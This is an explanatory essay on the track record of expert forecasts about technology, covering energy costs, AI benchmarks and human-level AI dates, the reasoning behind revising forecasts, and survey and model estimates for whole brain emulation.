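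Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, warns in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, that the study covers a particular period and technologies whose costs are correlated. If the errors for the six technologies had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much evidence as about 1.7 independent cases (6/(1 + 5 × 0.5)), which would be too few to conclude that energy experts are always too pessimistic. But the pessimism seems to have persisted, since *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies in which many forecasts, especially for solar power and batteries, were still too pessimistic.

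### What goes with accuracy

Experts have erred in both directions. The vaccine and energy experts were too pessimistic, while Kahn and Wiener were far too optimistic and most of the inventions the RAND panel forecast never arrived. The choice of questions may explain part of this. A list of imagined inventions will include many that turn out to be impossible or unwanted, and forecasts of when those will arrive can only err by being too optimistic. Wind turbines, by contrast, already worked in 2015 and a large industry was selling them, so they only had to be improved. If this explanation is right, correcting every survey by the same number of years would make some of them less accurate.

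The stated ranges were wrong more consistently. The outcome fell outside the central range for vaccines and for both onshore and offshore wind power. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, say that reviews of past forecasts also often find that real values fall outside the experts' ranges too frequently. One would expect this if experts allow for the doubts they are aware of but not for the blind spots they share.

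Forecasts should get worse as their time horizon lengthens, and Fye and colleagues found that time horizon and method were the only attributes with a statistically significant effect. Mullins found no such effect for time horizon. About a third of the forecasts in her study were hits, whether the horizon was ten years or more than twenty. But the window for counting a forecast as a hit widens with the horizon, so lucky hits become more likely. By her figures, a random guess succeeds 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. A constant hit rate of about 35% is therefore well above chance at ten years but barely above it at thirty.

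Forecast accuracy varies by subject in nearly every study. Albright found forecasts about computing and communication far more accurate than those about other fields, and Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest. In Kott and Perconti's study, statements about sensors, communications and command systems scored 0.87 on average, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65. They calculate that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Their test treats the 81 statements as independent, but many of the successful ones probably came true partly for the same reason, cheap electronics.

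Mullins's results show that a difference between subjects can easily be mistaken for a difference between methods. Quantitative trend analysis had the best record of the larger groups, with 48% hits, but its hit rate was 68% in a NASA report on space, 43% in United Nations forecasts of urban and rural population, and 20% in a United Nations report on agriculture. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from a single RAND survey, so the gap between experts and trend analysis may reflect RAND's choice of inventions as much as the experts' ability to forecast.

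Whether a technology had a steady, measured trend probably explains part of both patterns. Albright suggests that accurate long-range forecasts about computers were possible because people could already see in 1967 that computers were getting steadily better and cheaper. Forecasters had no comparable trend to work from for human hibernation.

A past trend helps forecasters only while it continues, as the wind-power forecasts show, and a new technology may have too little history to reveal one. Even then, experts can help more by judging a technology's design than by guessing its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each had to be adapted to its site. The researchers then used the record of older technologies with similar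 features to estimate how fast its cost would fall. For solar panels, onshore wind power and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with the real costs by 83% to 100%.

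## How forecasts about AI have fared

Researchers have measured some trends in AI, such as scores on standard tests, but they have no such record for machines that outdo people at everything. The dates for many forecasts about test scores and other near-term questions have now passed, so researchers can check how accurate those forecasts were. For human-level AI, they can only look at how the forecast date has changed from one survey to the next.

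### Thirty-two tasks from the 2016 survey

AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, also asked AI researchers about 32 narrower tasks, such as writing a top-forty hit. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would be until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared the median answers with what had happened by February 2023.

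By then, six and a half years had passed. Because the definition gives a laboratory up to a year to do the task, Levermore scored the forecasts at five and a half years. He judged that AI systems had publicly achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, but thought the right count could be anywhere from 7 to 15. The median answers implied about 9.

Forecasters can get the total number of completed tasks right but be wrong about which ones. The Brier score measures accuracy on each task, and lower is better. The researchers scored 0.19, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Someone who knew in advance that 31% of the tasks would be done, and gave every task that probability, would have scored 0.21, so the researchers' knowledge of particular tasks helped, but not a great deal. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31.

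He then checked whether all the dates had been too early or too late. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. Multiplying by 1.2 gave a score of 0.25, and dividing by 1.2 gave 0.21. If the researchers had shared a large error in one direction on most tasks, one of these changes should have improved the score.

The test is cruder than it looks because Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest stated probability. A 50% chance within five years counted as 50%. Stretching that forecast by a factor of 1.2 made it a 50% chance within six years, which was past his cut-off, so it counted as only 10%. Most tasks had a stated probability at exactly five years, so part of the increase from 0.19 to 0.25 may come from the rounding.

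The forecasts also erred in opposite directions, which the good total doesn't show. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. A reader interested only in language models would have found the forecasts too cautious.

Levermore expected to have about twice as much data after another five years. He used only the answers to the fixed-probabilities wording, because the shortest period in the fixed-years wording was ten years and did not end until 2026.

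### The 2022 tournament

Language models also caused the largest surprises in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025.

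The table gives the probabilities for four AI results that did happen, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result that AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
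| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results were not independent, since better language models raised them all together. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, which exaggerates how badly both groups did. The results are closer to one surprise than four, and things with a 10% chance do happen. But the experts gave every result a higher probability than the superforecasters did, so their forecasts about AI were better.

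The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the low figures. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The wind-power experts had been too pessimistic, perhaps because wind power was already a large industry, while carbon capture had barely begun.

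Superforecasters and subject experts were almost equally accurate over the 38 questions, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Taking the median of their forecasts removed much of the individual error, improving accuracy by roughly one standard deviation compared with individual forecasters, but the groups still gave low probabilities to the AI results.

The individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median forecast seemed to do slightly better than the no-change rule, but not better than the trend rule. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favored these rules. Expert forecasts may be more useful on questions where a trend is about to break.

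### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Some of its forecasts were out of date almost immediately.

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

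The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a reader commented under its post that the hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The best earlier models had solved one problem each and three between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast of 14% for 2026 equals about two problems, so it missed by about three. It was still clearly too low, but the percentages make the error look more precise than it is.

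In spring 2026 the panel forecast the 80% time horizon of AI systems, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests these systems on software tasks. METR rates each task by how long a human expert needs for it, and a system's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds four times out of five. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

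On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was 18 minutes short of the experts' median. A single model had just doubled the record, and a further rise of more than about 10% by the end of the year would make the experts' median too low.

The experts also gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while the superforecasters put it at 2028. The experts therefore expected the horizon to grow 2.3-fold in the last eight months of 2026, and then to take up to four more years to grow by about the same factor again. A slowdown that sharp is possible, but a forecast of one needs a reason, such as an expected shortage of computing power.

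### Enthusiasts who expected fast progress

Not every group was too cautious. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025. Their forecasts for five standard tests were fairly good. AI Digest had recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

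| Question | Figure shown when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
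| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it appears. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Eli Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that 275 of the 413 forecasters answered after that announcement, so two-thirds of the group already knew about more than half of the year's eventual gain.

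The revenue forecast was the clearest miss. It was too low, even though the respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and Epoch AI estimates that the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the corrected figure would have produced too low a forecast, at $19.2 billion.

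They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose: 60% for computer attacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, but the low forecast for weapons is consistent with a study that Epoch AI mentions, in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work.

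This survey recruited people who followed AI closely and expected fast progress. Such a group will look skilful whenever progress is fast, as optimists about wind power did after its costs fell. The respondents also forecast only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast up to three. The results are consistent with close followers of AI having noticed something most experts missed, but they would look much the same if the respondents were habitual optimists and progress happened to be fast that year.

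### The date for human-level AI

AI Impacts has asked about HLMI in four surveys, the latest conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. For each survey, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the date by which respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
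|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Other sources give slightly different years. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts reports a combined forecast of 36.6 years, which gives early 2059 when counted from that summer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes a later paper that gives 2060; the difference is due to rounding. For the 2016 survey, Levermore gives 2056, which is 40 years later. That was the median answer among people asked for a year, whereas 2061 comes from the curve that combines both wordings of the question.

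Forecasts for full automation of labour have also moved earlier but remain much later than those for HLMI. In 2016 and 2022 the combined date was more than sixty years after the one for HLMI, which puts it around 2120 or later. It was 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in December 2024. The median answers to the fixed-probabilities wording also moved earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, gives 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. By 2023 these had fallen to 40, 70 and 100 years.

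Between 2023 and 2024, the forecast date for full automation moved 18 years earlier, while the date for HLMI moved only 5 years earlier. The wait for HLMI fell by a quarter, from 24 years to 18, and the wait for full automation fell by a fifth, from 93 years to 74. Whatever changed respondents' minds seems to have shortened both waits by a similar factor, without making the two dates more consistent with each other.

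The 2042 forecast was already 21 months old when it was published. Respondents answered seven months before AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and only 10% of the people invited took part. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, a full sample would give an earlier date.

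A more recent survey gives a later date. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

The 2050 date does not account for the 20% chance that the panel never reaches such agreement this century. An overall 50% chance corresponds to 62.5% of the remaining 80%, which falls halfway between the dates for 50% and 75%, at about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but 2057 is a fairer comparison with 2042 than 2050 is.

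The definitions make the gap of about fifteen years more puzzling, because AGI as the panel defines it looks easier to achieve than HLMI, yet the panel expects it later. The panel's AGI has to outperform a very good professional (at the 90th percentile) on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as a person. HLMI has to do physical work too, and more cheaply than people.

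Part of the gap could come from the condition about agreement, since a majority of panellists might take years to accept that AGI had arrived. Questions about what panellists will conclude are easy to misreport. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account of another such question after criticism. It had asked experts what share of panellists would choose a description of fast AI progress by 2030, and had reported their average guess, 23%, as the probability of that progress. But an expert could expect 23% of colleagues to choose that description and still be almost certain that it would be wrong.

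### Why good forecasters can't predict their own revisions

The HLMI date has moved earlier in every survey since the first. Whether readers should expect it to move earlier again in the next survey, and adjust the date now, depends on how a good forecaster's views should change.

Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and knows that an experiment next year will move her estimate to either 60% or 30%. If she thought both results equally likely, she would expect her estimate to average 45% after the experiment, so she should say 45% today. Her 40% makes sense only if the encouraging result has a one-in-three chance, because a third of 60 plus two-thirds of 30 is 40. In general, a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. She can expect her estimate to change, but not to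 rise or fall on average. A sequence of estimates with this property is called a martingale.

Dates follow a different pattern, because a year without an arrival is evidence. The 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI and nobody has learned anything else, the 10% chance of arrival by then drops out. Of the remaining 90 percentage points, 40 cover the years from 2028 to 2047, so the chance of arrival by 2047 falls to 40/90, or 44%. The date with a 50% chance moves to the year in which the original forecast reached 55%, a few years after 2047.

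If an invention has not arrived and there is no other news, a sound forecaster should move the predicted date later. How far depends on the forecast. Someone in 2016 who thought an invention was certain to arrive within 40 years, and equally likely in each of them, would have given it an even chance of arriving by 2036. After eight years without it, 32 years remain and the even-chance date is 2040, half a year later for every year that passed. If the chance of success is the same each year however long the wait has been, as with rolling a six on a die, the date moves a full year every year.

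This is consistent with the martingale rule. The forecaster's probability that the invention will arrive by a fixed year falls if nothing has happened yet and jumps to 100% if the invention arrives. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average to zero. But people who are still waiting are always in the first situation, so they should expect forecast dates to slip unless they learn something encouraging.

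### What the shifts towards earlier dates prove

By this standard, the 2061 date forecast in 2016 should have moved somewhat later by 2024, but it moved 19 years earlier. Respondents must have been reacting to something other than the passage of time, and the obvious candidate is progress in language models. Twelve of the 19 years came between the summer 2022 and October 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

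A change in who answered could also shift the forecast date. The surveys before 2023 drew on two conferences and the later ones on six publication venues, but respondents from the added venues had similar opinions to the rest. Wording is unlikely to explain the shift, since the questions stayed nearly the same. If the wording made every date fifteen years too late, the differences between the dates would still be correct.

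The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people each time, so shifts in its results reflect changes of opinion rather than changes in the sample. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is the technology of a century and 9 the technology of a millennium. The average rose slightly in both groups, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most participants changed their rating by no more than one level.

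The earlier forecasts may still have been reasonable. If a good forecaster's date were equally likely to move earlier or later each time, three shifts would all go in the same direction one time in four. The first shift was also quite small, only a year or two over six years. One large surprise can explain most of the remaining change, and good forecasters sometimes meet large surprises.

Slow learning is a more worrying explanation. Suppose new evidence justifies moving the forecast from 2060 to 2040 at once, but respondents move only half the remaining distance at each survey. The next three surveys will give 2050, 2045 and 2042.5. Anyone who notices the pattern can predict the next shift and do better than the experts. Surveys of a whole field could easily show this pattern, because some researchers follow the news about general AI closely and others concentrate on their own narrow problem.

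The real series looks rather like this, with a shift of 12 years followed by one of 5, and the surveys were about equally far apart. If every later shift were 5/12 of the one before, the date would settle at about 2038. But two shifts aren't enough to tell whether people were learning slowly or responding promptly to two pieces of news. The calculation also assumes that people had no new reason to change their minds after 2022.

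Extrapolating in a straight line gives quite different answers. From 2016 to 2024, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier by a little over two years for each year that passed. If this continued, the forecast date would match the current year around 2030, or in 2027 using only the surveys since 2022. The choice of method changes the answer by more than a decade, and all of the methods predict what researchers will say, which may differ from what machines will do.

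The scored forecasts are better evidence of slow learning. Both the 2022 tournament and the 2025 panel underestimated test scores, although by 2025 everyone could see that earlier forecasts had been too low. Well-calibrated forecasters who had learned from the first error would not be expected to err in the same direction again. This evidence is only suggestive because there are so few independent cases, and it applies more to test scores than to HLMI. It gives readers some reason to expect the next survey's date to be earlier than 2042, and so to favor an earlier date now, but it doesn't establish how many years earlier.

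### Predictions from before the surveys

Older predictions of human-level AI have a reputation for the opposite fault, being too early, because many of the predicted dates passed without it. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another considerably and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed.

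AI Impacts warns that errors in the analysis put the similarity between expert and non-expert forecasts in doubt, though people have often cited it as proof that expertise is worthless for predicting AI. Even if the similarity is real, it is weak evidence for that conclusion, because lay people may be repeating what they have heard from experts. The finding that experts contradict one another doesn't depend on comparing them with non-experts.

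AI Impacts also found that recent predictions looked fairly similar to older ones, apart from the very oldest. It treats this as weak evidence that forecasters don't respond much to what they learn. A common joke is that AI is always 20 or 30 years away, and AI Impacts found slight signs that predictions cluster at around 20 years.

Forecasts that keep putting success the same number of years away can be reasonable, as the die shows, but they become harder to defend the longer people wait. Suppose that in 1960, 1980 and 2000 forecasters gave an even chance of success within 20 years. If those odds had been correct each time, the chance of reaching 2020 without success would have been one in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Reaching 2020 without success would therefore count against the forecasts, though not conclusively.

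AI Impacts expected two biases to make predictions too early. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, which it thought could move the median by around two decades. People are also more likely to publish a prediction when they think the event is near, which it thought would shift predictions by less than a decade. Surveys avoid most of the second bias because they include people who would not have published a prediction.

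These expected biases are compatible with the scored forecasts, which were too late far more often than too early, because the scored forecasts and forecasts of HLMI are about different things. A researcher can expect AI to pass a mathematics test later than it does and also underestimate how much work remains between passing tests and replacing mathematicians. The first error makes the forecast date for HLMI later, the second makes it earlier, and nobody knows which is larger.

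### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

The tournament indirectly tested whether people with the best short-range records can be trusted on the long range. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on humanity's long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not share a distinctive view of the dangers up to 2100.

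That result concerns risks rather than dates, and someone can expect HLMI soon without expecting it to be dangerous. The short-range record also doesn't help readers choose between long-range views, because accurate short-range forecasters gave different answers about 2100. If they had all given similar answers, readers would have had some reason to prefer those answers.

AI Digest's survey comes closer to testing dates. People who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast 2025 outcomes slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lifland says that the good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest HLMI in about 2030, the survey's median date. The same argument would also support later dates, because many of the people who gave them forecast the benchmarks just as well.

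Forecasters can agree about test scores and disagree about HLMI because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who forecast AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree largely about how much progress towards HLMI a high test score indicates. Suppose one forecaster gave a 40% chance to the score that AI went on to reach, and the other gave it 35%. A reader who began by trusting them equally should now give the first a weight of 53% (40 divided by 75), a small change even if the score was measured perfectly, because their forecasts were so similar.

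Outcomes in the wider economy can separate them better. Someone who thinks that test scores exaggerate usefulness should expect slow revenue growth, and the near-fivefold growth of 2025 counts against that view. But it doesn't settle when HLMI will arrive, since companies can sell a lot of software that helps workers but can't replace them.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. If he does, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only slightly more probability than the experts, 99% against 91%, and the result will be very little evidence of whose later dates to trust.

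## What surveys say about whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Neuroscientists who answered a 2024 survey typically gave a human emulation an even chance of existing by about 2125, while estimates from a computer-based forecast and a forecasting website fell in the 2060s and 2070s. All of these dates depend on facts about the brain that nobody knows yet. AI forecasters can check at least some of their predictions against test scores and revenue, but people who forecast whole brain emulation have almost no comparable data.

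### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to scan it, turn the scan into a working model and run the model on a computer. For the scan, they usually cut preserved tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from image to image. The gaps where neurons connect are 20 to 30 nanometres wide, so the images have to be very sharp. Maximilian Schons, a physician who led a large review of the field in 2025, estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the images of one human brain would fill about a billion terabytes. Software does most of the tracing but makes mistakes, and correcting a single mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human about 86 billion.

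The resulting wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how each neuron responds to its inputs or how the connections change when the animal learns. Researchers therefore also record living neurons and adjust the model until it behaves like them. The best recordings cover about 80% of the neurons in a zebrafish larva, half in the worm *C. elegans*, 2% in a mouse and almost none in a human.

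Computers can already run a crude model the size of a human brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of natural speed. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show single cells. Schons concludes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the main difficulty is now getting the biological data to set each neuron's parameters, rather than computing.

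### The survey of neuroscientists

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, report a survey they ran between August and October 2024. They invited researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories in the brain, and people with abstracts at COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. About 12% of the engram researchers and 7% of the conference group replied. Of these 312 respondents, 230 finished the questionnaire.

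Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each species. The medians were as follows.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median date for a human emulation, 2125, is approximate because respondents had to pick from a list of years that went up in tens from 2025 to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". Respondents whose estimates fell between two options would have picked the nearer one, so the median could stand for any year from about 2110 to 2137. The survey also used only the fixed-probabilities wording, which produced the earlier dates in the AI surveys. If it had the same effect here, asking for the chance of an emulation by given years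 would have produced a later date.

Respondents also answered questions about brains preserved with chemical fixatives and deep cooling. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a successfully preserved brain "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". This is a much weaker claim than saying that someone could emulate the brain. For an emulation that reproduces the animal's memories, the median was 40% if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had detailed recordings from the same animal. Answers about decoding memories peaked near 10% and 75%, so few respondents held a view close to the 41% median.

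These answers don't fit the dates well. The median respondent gave only a 62% chance that a brain could, in theory, be emulated from even a complete map of it and detailed recordings of its cells. Yet the median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200. Some respondents may have had another method in mind, and the two medians may come from different people. But the wording may also have led respondents to assume that an emulation will arrive, as the wording of the AI surveys perhaps did for machines.

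Expertise made no significant difference to whether respondents thought memories could be read from a preserved brain. People's ratings of their own expertise in memory storage, brain preservation and neural modelling correlated with their answers at −0.08, −0.01 and 0.14. The engram researchers gave a lower median than the conference group (30% against 50%), but with at most 33 people in the smaller group, the survey could easily miss a real difference of that size. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found one small exception: people who knew more about memory storage were slightly more doubtful about emulating a brain without recordings from the same animal. Still, if specialists knew something decisive about reading memories from structure, their answers would probably differ more from those of other respondents.

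The organisers have a stake in the subject. In the preprint, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose a grant from CryoDAO, a research association that has one of them on its board. Two of the three work for organisations that preserve brains or bodies. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't fill the sample with enthusiasts. They have published the questions and answers, so anyone can check the wording.

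### Other dates, and what they are dates for

In 2005 William Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to reports on emerging technologies when people would be able to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* reports that their median answer was 2085 and that few of them worked in AI. An AI system might fit that description without copying a brain.

The forecast in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) is even less directly about whole brain emulation. Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience, and the median answer was a 50% chance that such systems would exist by 2050. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely type to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first such systems to be based on machine learning, so the 2050 date is mostly a forecast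 about AI. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey probably attracted people who find digital minds plausible.

Two other forecasts can be compared with the neuroscientists' answer. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimate for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073 as of October 2025, based on 173 forecasters. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) calculated an even chance of emulation by 2064, assuming it is ever achieved.

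| Source | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge's survey, from AI Impacts | Machines functionally equivalent to the brain | 2085 |
| Sandberg | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | At least one human emulation | 2125 |
| Caviola and Saad | Computer capable of subjective experience | 2050 |
| Metaculus | Full emulation of a human brain | 2073 |

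### How Sandberg's model turns assumptions into a date

A Monte Carlo model draws random values for everything uncertain, works out the result and repeats this many times. Sandberg did so 100,000 times.

Each run first samples how much biological detail an emulation needs, usually something close to the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and this determines how much computing power it takes. The run then samples a computing budget of between $1 million and $1 billion and a curve for how fast computers improve. The hardware is ready in the year when the budget first buys enough power. Separately, the run samples a year within the following three decades when serious research on scanning begins. Scanning typically takes about ten years from then. The time needed for the neuroscience varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. The emulation arrives when the last of the hardware,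 the scanning and the neuroscience is ready.

Suppose research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, the neuroscience takes 35 and the hardware is ready in 2055. The emulation arrives in 2065, when the neuroscience is finished. Having the hardware ten years sooner would not change that date, but finishing the neuroscience ten years sooner would bring it forward to 2055.

Half of the successful runs produced an emulation by 2064, and the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of these runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of all runs, computers stopped improving before they were good enough, so emulation never arrived. Including these failures moves the date by which emulation has an even chance of arriving from 2064 to about 2072, although Sandberg warns against taking the 20% seriously as a probability.

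The model's date depends most on the curve it assumes for computing. The main version uses an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off. Fitting the same kind of curve to different historical data gives a median of 2059, but more than half of the runs now fail. An exponential curve, which never levels off, gives a later date, 2115, because it follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Changing the computing curve can move the date by half a century even when the assumptions about brains stay the same.

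All 100,000 runs draw on what Sandberg calls his own guesses, so they share any errors in them. The model also has no budget for scanning. Schons extrapolates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, a hundred times the largest computing budget in the model. If the model included that cost, scanning would probably come last far more often than 8% of the time.

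### What none of the forecasters know

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. About 70% of the neuroscientists agreed that long-term memories lie primarily in the connections between neurons, called synapses, and the strength of those connections, not in molecular details. But a majority also thought that reading out a memory would require measuring at least some individual biomolecules, and the neuroscientists disagreed about which features matter. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, write that the dominant view in the field was that memories are stored at synapses, although conclusive evidence was still missing. That view may well be right, but if it is wrong, most of the field shares the error.

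Researchers also don't know whether a brain's structure is enough to work out how it functions. 46% of respondents agreed that a perfect static snapshot of a brain could reveal at least one specific memory, while 32% disagreed. The answer matters more for large brains than for small ones. Schons thinks that recording a whole mouse brain neuron by neuron may not be possible until late this century, if ever. Emulating a mouse or human brain sooner would mean inferring much of its activity from dead tissue, which he calls speculative.

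The cost of scanning is just as uncertain. According to Schons, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. To map a whole brain for about a billion dollars, the total cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. From $1,000, that is about 7 halvings for the mouse and 17 for the human. If the cost halved every two years from 2026, a human map would cost a billion dollars by around 2059, or by around 2092 if it halved every four years. Progress may also come in jumps. In 2025 Google released a tracing tool, PATHFINDER, which Schons says cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, equivalent to more than six halvings at once.

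Funding depends on people outside neuroscience. Schons thinks a good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons would need around $100 million in investment. A single government or rich donor could provide that, but a survey of neuroscientists can't show whether one will.

### How one wrong assumption moves all three dates

As of late 2024, the neuroscientists' median forecasts for emulating a brain were about 21 years away for a worm, 41 for a mouse and 101 for a human. These three forecasts aren't independent, and the table shows how they would change if all respondents shared one mistaken assumption.

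| | Worm | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey medians | 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| One missing discovery delays everything by 20 years | 2065 | 2085 | 2145 |
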